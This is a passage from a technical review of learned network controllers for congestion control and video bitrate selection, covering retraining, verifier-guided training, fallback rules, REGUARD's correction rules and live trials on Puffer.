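| Retrained with Genet's increasingly difficult traces | 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.119 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

On ordinary traces, all three versions have a gap at least eight times as large as the original's. Retraining on all kinds of difficult traces halved the gap on REGUARD's traces but made it fifteen times as large on ordinary ones, which presumably represent the conditions most connections would usually face.

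This is weaker evidence against retraining in general than it appears. In the second row, Sage got worse on three of the five kinds of difficult trace it had just been retrained on, so the training procedure may be at fault. Sage learns from recordings, and Hè and colleagues retrained it on recordings of its own behaviour on the difficult traces. These show the consequences of Sage's mistakes, but not what BBR did in the same conditions. Orca, by contrast, could try new actions during retraining.

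The mix for the third row also contained no ordinary traces. When Chen and colleagues left ordinary traces out, Orca's performance on random traces collapsed too. Both results are consistent with a rule of keeping most of the training ordinary.

Results for the other two controllers were mixed. Retraining on all kinds of difficult traces reduced the load balancer Park's gap on REGUARD's traces by 60%, while its gap on ordinary traces stayed below 0.005. The same retraining reduced Pensieve's gap by only 8%, and Genet's training method more than doubled it.

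Retraining a controller does not guarantee good behaviour, even on the traces used for retraining. The right mix of traces makes good behaviour on similar traces more likely, but engineers can find that mix only by testing.

### Rewarding the controller for being provable

A verifier can check all inputs in a range at once, so its results could guide training better than individual traces. The obvious method, adding a bonus to the reward whenever the verifier proves the requirement, gives an untrained network little guidance. There are many more ways to break a requirement than to meet it, so the network almost never earns the bonus and usually receives the same zero whether its last change helped or not.

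Yang and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. At each training step, interval arithmetic gives a range that contains every window the controller could choose under the stated conditions. The score is the share of this range that the requirement allows:

score = length of the allowed part / length of the whole range

It is 1 if the whole range is allowed, which amounts to a proof, and 0 if none of it is.

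Suppose the last window was 100 packets, queueing delay has been short, and the window must not shrink. Cubic now computes a window of 110 packets. Over all the short delays considered, the network's output *a* lies between −0.2 and 0.1. Orca multiplies Cubic's window by 2^(2*a*), so the new window lies between 83.4 and 126.4 packets, a change of −16.6 to +26.4. The score is the fraction of this range that meets the requirement, which is 26.4/43, or 0.61. If training raises the lowest output to −0.05, the smallest possible window is 102.6 packets and the score is 1. The calculation includes Cubic's window, so a proof applies to the window the connection uses, not just to the network's output.

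The training program combines the score with Orca's usual reward:

new reward = (1 − λ) × Orca's reward + λ × score

Yang and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.25. They trained one model on the two-part rule about delay, averaging the score over the two parts, and another on the rule about measurement errors.

The score has two weaknesses. It is 0 for any range entirely outside the allowed region, however close, so a controller that is wrong for every input considered gets no more guidance than a yes-or-no verdict would give. It also measures the share of bad outcomes, not their size. A range from −10 to +30 packets scores 0.75 and a range from −1 to +1 scores 0.5, although the first includes a cut ten times as large.

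### How much of the controller the proofs cover

The later version of this work, *Canopy*, still uses the verifier's score to guide training. The figures here are those that Yang and colleagues gave in the first version, *C3*. During each test run, they divided the input range named in the requirement into 50 slices at every decision and tried to prove the requirement for each slice. The ranges in the table cover different kinds of trace and buffer sizes:

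| Requirement | Slices proved for Orca | Slices proved for C3 | Decisions where C3 had all 50 slices proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long queue: don't grow the window | 24–44% | 54–69% | 50–66% |
| Short queue: don't shrink the window | 14–43% | 67–75% | 62–71% |

The rule on measurement errors was proved for all slices in 44 to 70% of C3's decisions, compared with less than 5% of Orca's.

Only the queueing delay varies within a slice, while throughput, loss and the other inputs keep the values just measured, so these are not shares of the whole input space. A full proof at one decision means the controller would have obeyed the rule there for any delay in the range, but it does not cover a connection with a different throughput or loss rate. The controller may still obey the rule at decisions without a full proof.

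Training on the delay rule also gave C3 a lower 95th-percentile queueing delay than Orca, by 7 to 38% on links with small buffers and 29 to 78% on links with large ones. With small buffers, C3 also used 0.1% more of the link on synthetic traces and 5% more on recorded ones, and it lost 18 to 30% fewer packets. With large buffers and highly variable bandwidth, it used 7.5% less of the link than Orca. Yang and colleagues explain that a large buffer takes time to drain, and the part of the rule that protects throughput applies only once the queue is short.

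The weight λ sets this trade-off, and a controller can become less useful as it becomes easier to prove correct. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered delay by another 32% but also lowered utilisation by 8.2%. Raising it to 0.75 lowered them by 42% and 10.1%.

When Yang and colleagues added 5% noise to the measured delay, the model trained on the error rule lost at most 2% of its utilisation, while Orca lost up to 18%. This agrees with the noise tests by Chen and colleagues. But Canopy's queue was longer than Orca's in those tests, so they don't confirm the shorter delays. The queue may have been longer because Chen and colleagues used a model trained for robustness.

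The main drawback is slower training. Orca trained at 29.6 epochs per second and C3 at 6.2. During training, the verifier divided each range into five slices and checked every slice for both parts of the delay rule. With a single slice, C3 trained at 17.7 epochs per second, but the looser bounds gave poorer guidance, and the 95th percentile of delay was 1.88 times as high. Ten slices lowered delay by 27% compared with five, but C3 then used less of the link and training slowed to 3.4 epochs per second.

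Training with a verifier makes it possible to prove that the controller obeys the rule at many more decisions, and each proof is a guarantee for that one decision. The training doesn't guarantee that the controller obeys the rule everywhere, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### Choosing among trained copies

Copies of the same controller can earn similar rewards and still learn different rules, as the work on whiRL 2.0 found for Aurora. An operator could therefore train several copies and keep the best, but ordinary tests can't show which copy is best if the copies differ mainly under conditions the tests don't include.

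Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, train several copies of a network independently and keep those that disagree least. Copies that have learned the right response to a situation should respond alike, while those that haven't will probably differ. For each pair of copies, a verifier finds the largest difference between their outputs over an entire range of inputs, including inputs not seen in training. Each copy's score is its average disagreement with the others. The method discards the copies with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the rest and repeats.

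Take four copies, A to D, whose largest disagreements are:

| Pair | A–B | A–C | B–C | A–D | B–D | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in output | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

D has an average of 1.5. The other three have averages of about 0.7, mostly because they disagree with D, and these fall to between 0.25 and 0.3 once D is removed. This doesn't require knowing the correct output for any input, which is useful for the same reason as in diffRL.

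The method needs no further training of the copies it keeps. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 6 for four copies to 120 for sixteen, and each pair requires several queries on two networks at once. This is feasible for Aurora, one of the test cases, but would take much longer for a network as large as Pensieve's. In the experiments, the remaining copies generally performed well under conditions absent from training.

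The verifier guarantees that the remaining copies never differ by more than a certain amount in the range. They could still all be wrong, because they were trained on the same data with the same reward and may have learned the same mistake. If every copy of Aurora slowed down on a clear link, for example, they would agree almost perfectly and the method would keep them. The method works best against errors that depend on chance in training.

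### Falling back to a simple rule

Disagreement can also serve as a warning while the controller is running. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) tested this on Pensieve in *Online Safety Assurance for Learning-Augmented Systems*. Pensieve did better than simple rules on networks like those in its training, but worse on different ones. They therefore switched to a simple rule, which picks the bitrate from the buffer level, when the network seemed unlike those in Pensieve's training.

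They tried three triggers for switching to the simple rule. The first detects inputs that differ from those in training. The second runs several independently trained copies of Pensieve and measures how much their choices differ. The third compares several neural networks' predictions of future reward. Their preliminary results suggest that switching avoids much of the loss on unfamiliar networks while keeping most of the benefit on familiar ones.

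Whether a trigger works depends on the failure. A check for unfamiliar inputs would easily catch the nearly dead link on which Pensieve requested its highest bitrate. The third trigger could miss it if all the networks made the same wrong prediction. Sage's slow recovery after a drop in bandwidth would be harder to detect, because Sage would measure the same low sending rate, few losses and short queue on an ordinary slow link.

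If the threshold is too low, the simple rule takes over on networks where the learned controller is better, and if it is too high, the switch comes only after the damage is done. Switching also doesn't undo earlier decisions, so a player that has already requested too large a segment will stall unless it can cancel the download.

A failed proof could also trigger the fallback. Yang and colleagues attempted a proof at each decision in their tests, so a sender could use the network's output only when the proof succeeds and Cubic's window otherwise. With C3 and the delay rule, Cubic would take over at 29 to 50% of decisions. But a fallback guarantees a requirement only if the simple controller meets it, and Cubic breaks the part of the delay rule that applies to long queues, because it keeps increasing its window until packets are lost, however long the queue gets.

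### Rules learned from failures

REGUARD keeps the controller running and corrects individual decisions. Hè and colleagues derive the corrections from the traces that their search found. At each decision in these traces, they compare the controller's action with that of the best reference. If the reference did clearly better, they label the state "push harder" or "back off". Otherwise they label it "abstain". A program called NetNomos then learns short rules that predict the label from the controller's current inputs.

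One rule for Sage applies when all of the following are true:

- the highest and the lowest recent loss are both in the bottom quarter of their values on ordinary traces

- the highest and the average recent delivery rate are both in the bottom tenth

The rule applies when a sender is still slow although the losses have stopped, as Sage was after bandwidth returned. REGUARD then raises Sage's output by a small fixed step.

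An engineer who reads this rule can see a possible problem. Hè and colleagues say the rule covers cases where delay isn't severe either, but it has no condition on delay. On a link that really is slow and has a large buffer, Sage could be using all the capacity without losing a packet, and the rule would still push it to send more. The queue would grow until another rule took effect or packets were lost.

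The labels for Sage are also less certain than those for the other two controllers. For Park, every reference policy starts from a copy of the same simulated situation, so its choice directly indicates what Park should have done. Sage and BBR run on separate copies of the link from the start, so by the time Sage makes a bad decision, BBR may have a different queue and history, and its action then isn't necessarily right for Sage. The small step limits the harm from a wrong label.

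Pensieve chooses from a list of bitrates, so the rules for it limit the bitrate. For example, one rule caps it at 750 kbps if the buffer is nearly empty, throughput was recently very low, a recent download was very slow and the next segment is large. If Pensieve's choice is above the limit, REGUARD uses the permitted bitrate that Pensieve rates highest. For Park, the rules determine which servers are allowed. One rule allows the fastest server again when the cluster is lightly loaded and the slow server that Park overuses is busier than the rest.

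### What the rules achieve

Hè and colleagues tested the first set of rules on traces that they had not used for learning. The figures are gaps to the reference, adjusted for the size of the rewards:

| Controller | REGUARD's traces, without rules | REGUARD's traces, with rules | Reduction | Ordinary traces, without rules | Ordinary traces, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 633 | 94.8 | 85% | 0.565 | 0.459 |
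| Sage | 0.288 | 0.058 | 80% | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Park | 0.335 | 0.091 | 73% | 0.0029 | 0.0023 |

Their abstract reports a reduction of 79 to 85%. The 79% figure is for Park and fits only if the gap without rules was 0.435, a value they report elsewhere. The reduction that matches their comparison of repairs is therefore 73%.

The rules slightly improved performance on ordinary traces, whereas all three ways of retraining Sage made its performance there much worse. The rules also helped on traces from other searches. On Genet's traces, for example, Sage's gap fell from 0.302 to 0.004. The rules therefore aren't fitted only to REGUARD's own traces. However, even after an 85% reduction, Pensieve's gap is still more than 160 times its original gap on ordinary traces.

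Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controller, added the new failures to the old ones and learned a new set of rules from all of them. The average gap the search could find for Sage fell from 63.8% to 15.3% in the next round, then to 3.8%, where it stayed. For Pensieve, the logarithm of the gap fell from 4.84 to 1.24, which means the gap fell from about 69,000 reward points to 17. They describe this as a reduction of roughly 75%, but that is the reduction in the logarithm, and the gap itself fell by more than 99.9%.

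Finding smaller gaps in a new search doesn't rule out larger ones. With the first set of rules, Park still had an average gap of 9.1% on the original difficult traces. The next search apparently ran against this same version, but the traces it found had an average gap of 6.2%, so it had settled on milder conditions than those already known. The worst-case theorem doesn't rule out larger gaps either, because it concerns the search and not the rules.

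The rules take little time to run. Sage has 10 milliseconds for each decision and used an average of 41% of that without rules and 48 to 50% with them, so the rules add less than a millisecond. Pensieve's share of its available time rose from 4% to between 11 and 32%, depending on the round, and Park's never exceeded 7%. Hè and colleagues conclude that REGUARD always meets its deadlines, but these averages don't show how long the slowest decisions took.

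The rules for Pensieve guarantee that, whenever the four conditions of the cap hold, the player will not request more than 750 kbps, regardless of the neural network's output. A small correction to Sage's output guarantees much less. If the original output would have cut the rate sharply, the corrected output may still cut it.

### Enforcing a requirement directly

If an engineer already knows the requirement, a hand-written check can sometimes enforce it without any learning. Take the rule that Orca must not shrink its window when the queue has been short. Code outside the network could apply

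new window = the larger of the proposed window and the previous one

whenever all recent delays are in the permitted range. Orca would then obey this half of the delay rule at every decision, while C3 provably obeys it at 62 to 71% of them after training that takes almost five times as long.

Such a check is also too rigid when a buffer is so small that packets are lost before the delay rises. The sender should then slow down, but the check forbids it. In C3's training, the rule contributes only a quarter of the reward, so the controller can learn to break it where doing so raises the total reward. The check also doesn't make a window grow, so a sender stuck at a low rate would stay there.

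The requirement on measurement errors is harder to enforce at run time, because it compares the controller's decisions on two inputs and the running code has only one. An engineer could limit how far the window may move in a single step, but this would also delay the response to a real drop in bandwidth. Changing the neural network is a more promising repair for this kind of requirement.

Training and run-time rules can also be combined, and a solver could check the combination. REGUARD's caps for Pensieve compare inputs with thresholds and then restrict the choice among six outputs, which solvers can express as linear conditions and case splits. A solver could therefore prove, for example, that Pensieve with these caps never requests 4300 kbps when the buffer is nearly empty and recent downloads were slow, even in states that no search has visited.

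## Risks of putting learned controllers into live networks

Engineers can choose the conditions for proofs and laboratory tests, but not those on a live network, which depend on the viewers and other senders. The largest public experiment on how bitrate controllers handle live conditions is Puffer, a free website that streams live television to US viewers. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) used it for a randomised trial.

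### The Puffer trial

Puffer randomly assigned each session to one of five controllers, and viewers didn't know which one they had. The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams totaling 13.1 years of video. Three of the controllers were hand-written. BBA limits segment size according to the buffer level, while MPC and RobustMPC predict throughput from the last five segments and plan several segments ahead. The other two were Pensieve and Yan and colleagues' own controller, Fugu.

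They measured picture quality by SSIM, which compares each compressed segment with the original picture. Higher values are better.

| Controller | Time stalled (%) | Stalling per hour (s) | Average SSIM (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13 | 4.7 | 16.64 |
| MPC | 0.22 | 7.9 | 16.61 |
| BBA | 0.19 | 6.8 | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | 0.17 | 6.1 | 16.26 |
| RobustMPC | 0.12 | 4.3 | 16.01 |

Pensieve delivered worse picture quality than BBA. It also stalled slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with more than two years of video per controller, the margin of error for each stalling figure was between 13 and 21% of its value, because only 4% of streams stalled. Mao and colleagues had reported gains of 12 to 25% for Pensieve, and most live tests would be too small to confirm or refute a gain of that size.

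The comparison wasn't entirely fair to Pensieve. The other four controllers received the SSIM of every available version of a segment, whereas Pensieve was trained to maximise bitrate. But BBA's average bitrate was also higher than Pensieve's, so the choice of quality measure can't be the only reason for Pensieve's weaker result. The comparison also covered many different programmes, while most of Pensieve's original evaluation used a single video.

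Facebook tested a similar controller on 30 million streams. According to the preprint by Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019), bitrate rose by 1.6%, and any change in stalling was too small to distinguish from noise.

### What training on live data changed

Fugu uses a neural network only to predict how long each version of a segment would take to download. A hand-written planner then chooses the bitrates for the next five segments. The actual download time is known within seconds, so every download on Puffer provides a labelled training example. Pensieve has to be trained in an environment that responds to its decisions, which in practice means a simulator.

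Fugu's network outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time. Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds of video, and a segment has a 90% chance of arriving in 1 second and a 10% chance of taking 8. A planner that used only the most likely time would predict no stall, but the expected stall is 0.1 × (8 − 3) = 0.5 seconds. Fugu's scoring formula subtracts 50 points for a stall of that length and adds about 17 for typical picture quality. When Yan and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a single predicted time, Fugu stalled five times as much.

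A version of Fugu trained in an emulator that replayed recorded broadband traces did far worse on live traffic than every other controller in the trial. The other controllers also ranked differently in the emulator, where Pensieve stalled least, so an operator who relied on the emulator's results would have picked the wrong controller.

Better traces did not fully solve the problem for Pensieve. Yan and colleagues retrained it on throughput recorded from Puffer's own viewers and tested it for a month. It improved but was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. The researchers suggest that replayed throughput leaves out too much, for example that a download's throughput depends partly on the segment's size.

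### Later results on Puffer

Fugu's designers retrained it every day on the previous two weeks of data, but couldn't show that this helped, because versions up to 11 months old did just as well. In *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*, Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024) followed the comparison for almost 900 days. Daily retraining reduced stalling by about 4% on average compared with a model that was never retrained. In some months the retrained model stalled half as much as the old one, and in others twice as much.

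According to the Memento paper, choosing training examples at random is a problem because most streams are alike, so a random sample contains many similar downloads and few unusual ones. Memento instead groups downloads into batches and measures how similar the batches are. When its memory is full, it is more likely to discard batches that have many close neighbours, and it retrains only when the remaining batches cover noticeably more kinds of download than before. In nine months on Puffer, Memento retrained seven times and stalled 14% less than a model that was never retrained, with 0.13% lower picture quality.

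Always keeping the examples with the largest prediction errors worked less well because it made the model forget ordinary traffic. Orca also forgot ordinary traffic when difficult traces dominated its retraining.

*Plume* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Plume sorts recorded traces into clusters and draws from each cluster equally often. If slow links make up 6% of the traces and form one of two clusters, they make up half of the training. The paper's controller, Gelato, learned in a simulator from Puffer traces and then ran on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023. It stalled 81% less than BBA, and its SSIM was 0.15 dB higher. It stalled 78% less than a version of Fugu trained in February 2019, and its SSIM was 0.12 dB higher.

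The 2020 trial therefore doesn't show that controllers trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator must perform worse than a simple rule on live traffic. Gelato differs from Pensieve in its inputs, reward and neural network, so balanced training explains only part of its success. A copy of Gelato trained on randomly drawn traces stalled 45% less than CausalSim, a tuned hand-written controller, and the copy trained with Plume stalled 75% less than CausalSim.

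### The same controllers in other places

Gelato was trained on traces from Puffer and tested live there. *Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions of Gelato, the 2019 Fugu and BBA on servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai. In that test, 11,156 paid participants in 93 countries watched for an average of 2 minutes and 45 seconds each. Both versions of Gelato still stalled less than Fugu on Puffer, but in the new test they stalled about 3.7 times as much as Fugu, while BBA stalled as much as Fugu. In São Paulo, both versions of Gelato stalled for more than 3% of the time.

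The results are preliminary because the test collected only 510 hours of video, 20 of them in Mumbai. The short sessions also give more weight to the first minute, when the buffer is still filling. This may favour Fugu, which can use TCP's measurements of the connection before the first segment. Gelato doesn't receive these measurements and relies partly on a record of stalls over the last 30 segments, which takes a minute to fill. Longer sessions would show how much of the reversal is due to the location.

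Hoffman and colleagues also argue that Puffer's audience has become unrepresentative because people with poor connections stop using it. Their evidence is that the 2019 version of Fugu stalled about half as much in February 2025 as in February 2019, although nobody had retrained it. Faster home connections could also explain the drop. Either way, conditions on Puffer have changed, so a good result there in 2025 is weaker evidence than one in 2019 that a controller works well for viewers with poor connections.

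### Sharing a link

These trials measured viewers' experience but not the controllers' effect on other traffic. Puffer served about 60 streams at a time across a country, so two of its viewers would rarely have shared a congested link. A bitrate controller can also do only limited harm to other traffic, because a separate congestion controller sets the sending rate. A learned congestion controller sets that rate itself, with no separate controller to limit it.

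Senders that run the same model can keep splitting a link unequally, as Aurora shows. Its inputs are all relative quantities and don't include its own sending rate. Suppose two Aurora senders share a 100 Mbps link at 10 and 90 Mbps, have the same minimum latency and choose their actions deterministically. They encounter almost the same queue and lose the same share of packets, so their inputs and outputs are almost the same. Aurora multiplies its rate by a factor that depends only on the output, so both rates change by almost the same percentage and one sender stays about nine times as fast as the other.

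AIMD's halvings and fixed increases, by contrast, move the two senders closer together. If both lose packets whenever the link is full, then

10 and 90 → halve to 5 and 45 → add 25 each → 30 and 70

30 and 70 → halve to 15 and 35 → add 25 each → 40 and 60

and after a third loss the rates reach 45 and 55. In practice, small differences in timing and Aurora's random draws would make the ratio drift, but nothing in the update formula pulls it back towards equal shares. As long as the inputs are identical, retraining can't fix this, because a network without random draws gives the same output for the same input.

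Senders running the same model also make the same mistakes, and may make them at the same time. Suppose each of 100 equally fast senders needlessly halves its rate in 1% of intervals. If the mistakes are independent, more than five senders make one together in fewer than one in a thousand intervals, so the link's traffic almost never falls by more than 2.5%. If the same measurement triggers the mistake in all of them, traffic falls by half in 1% of intervals. The average reduction is 0.5% in both cases, so testing one sender at a time would not reveal the difference. Cubic also runs on many machines, but operators have long experience of how Cubic senders behave together.

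### What the IETF asks for

In March 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) replaced its older guidelines for new congestion controllers with a document by Duke and Fairhurst. They emphasise comprehensive testing and validation to prevent harmful interactions with existing traffic, and they want new algorithms to promote stability across diverse network paths. Their framework is for assessing proposals, but an operator can run its own controller on its own servers without submitting it to the IETF.

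Current verification helps most with varied network paths, because one proof can cover a range of latencies and loss rates. Proofs about uncongested links only partly address efficiency. They can rule out a sender that never speeds up, but they don't establish how much of the link the sender will use.

The largest gap in verification is how learned controllers interact with existing traffic. The proofs for Aurora and Orca described earlier concern one sender and the measurements it receives. To check fairness, a solver would need a model in which two controllers affect the same queue. It could use two copies of the neural network, as diffRL does, but each copy would represent a separate sender, and the requirement would be that the slower sender eventually catches up. Because this requirement covers a sequence of decisions, the query would also grow with every step. For now, most evidence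 about these interactions has to come from experiments with competing senders.

### Explaining a network's choices

If stalls increase after an update, an operator needs to know which decisions caused them and why. Dethise, Canini and Kandula (2019) examined 6,816 of Pensieve's decisions on 142 test traces in *Cracking Open the Black Box*. Pensieve chose 750 kbps 47% of the time and 4300 kbps only 3% of the time. It almost never chose 1200 or 2850 kbps, and alternated between the bitrates on either side. On synthetic links with constant bandwidth, the average reward stayed within 0.15 points per segment of the ideal, which may explain why training never corrected this behavior.

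They also found that Pensieve's random choice of bitrate rarely mattered. The most probable bitrate had a probability above 95% in 77% of decisions, and below 50% in fewer than 1%. The proofs that treat the most probable bitrate as the decision therefore describe most of what the published Pensieve does on these traces.

To find out which inputs mattered, they used LIME, a tool that fits a simple linear formula to the network's behaviour around one decision. An input gets a large weight if small changes to it are likely to change the decision. Averaged over all decisions, three of the 25 inputs had 71.5% of the weight:

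| Input | Average share of the weight (%) |
|---|---|
| Previous bitrate | 37.7 |
| Buffer level | 18.4 |
| Latest throughput | 15.4 |

As a check, Dethise and colleagues replaced the other 22 inputs with their average values, and Pensieve's scores hardly changed. This is consistent with the later solver proof that, in two situations, Pensieve makes the same choice whatever the sizes of the next segment.

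These weights describe ordinary traces, so they could lead an operator to dismiss an input that matters in extreme conditions. The latest download time had an average weight of only 1.8%, but extreme download times may well be why Pensieve requested 4300 kbps on a nearly dead link.

LIME's formula also approximates the controller only near one input, and its weights are noisy. Dethise and colleagues could not explain why throughputs between 1000 and 1600 kbps seemed to have little influence on Pensieve's choices. They add that such tools explain single decisions and don't show where a sequence of decisions goes wrong. A solver can settle a narrower question with certainty, such as whether any download time in a given range can make Pensieve choose 4300 kbps with a nearly empty buffer.

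### Shipping a readable program instead

An operator could also train a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, to imitate the neural network. If the tree agrees with the network on 95% of decisions, it differs on two or three segments of a 48-segment video. The network's rare failures may be among those segments, so the tree may not explain the decisions the operator most needs to understand.

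The disagreement matters much less if the operator runs the tree and discards the network. An engineer can then read, test and verify the code that makes the decisions, and live tests can measure whether it performs better or worse than the network. The same is true of a short program that an engineer or a language model writes from scratch. Readable code can still be wrong, as the failures of BBR and Cubic show, but an engineer can correct one rule without altering the others.

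The simplest programs may sacrifice too much performance. Dethise and colleagues tried linear formulas for choosing bitrates, and preliminary tests showed lower video quality. When Yan and colleagues replaced Fugu's neural network with a linear predictor, video stalled 2.5 times as much. But Pensieve scored almost as well with three inputs as with 25, so a readable rule for ordinary links may not need to be long.

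Fugu is a compromise because engineers can read its planner but not its predictor. A wrong prediction can still cause a stall, but the operator can compare every prediction with the actual download time and detect when the predictor worsens. Pensieve offers no similar check because operators can't observe what would have happened with a different bitrate.

### Live use and its safeguards

Fugu and Gelato have served real viewers for years on Puffer, a research project, and Facebook's 30 million streams were a test. Neither deployment shows that a large commercial service relies on a learned controller in 2026. Hoffman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a lack of real-world feedback was holding back adoption. It is also hard to tell from outside which controller a service runs, and *VCCAnalyzer* (Kaneria, Ware and Seshan, 2025) presents a method just for identifying the congestion controllers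 that video services use. A learned controller could therefore fail in a commercial network without the public knowing it was involved, so a lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

Puffer's main safeguard is running several controllers side by side, which makes a bad one visible. How quickly this works depends on the size of the service. Yan and colleagues estimate that distinguishing two controllers whose true performance differs by 15% takes about two years of video. Puffer collected that much in 12 days across all its viewers. If it had limited a new controller to 1% of its traffic as a precaution, it would have needed more than three years. YouTube, which Yan and colleagues understand to have over 60 million streams at any time, would collect the same amount from 1% of its traffic in under two minutes, although a useful test would still have to include different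 days and times.

A large service encounters rare failures more often than a small one. Dietmüller and colleagues estimate that YouTube would need about 30 billion bitrate decisions a day. If one in a million were badly wrong, YouTube would make 30,000 bad decisions a day. Fallback rules can catch some of these bad decisions if the states that trigger them can be recognised in advance.

Comparing groups of viewers separately would reveal harm that an overall average can hide. In the Puffer trial, connections slower than 6 Mbps accounted for 14% of viewing time and 83% of stalls, so video on them stalled about 30 times as much per hour as on faster connections. If a new controller doubled stalling on the fast connections and reduced it by a quarter on the slow ones, the overall figure would still improve slightly.
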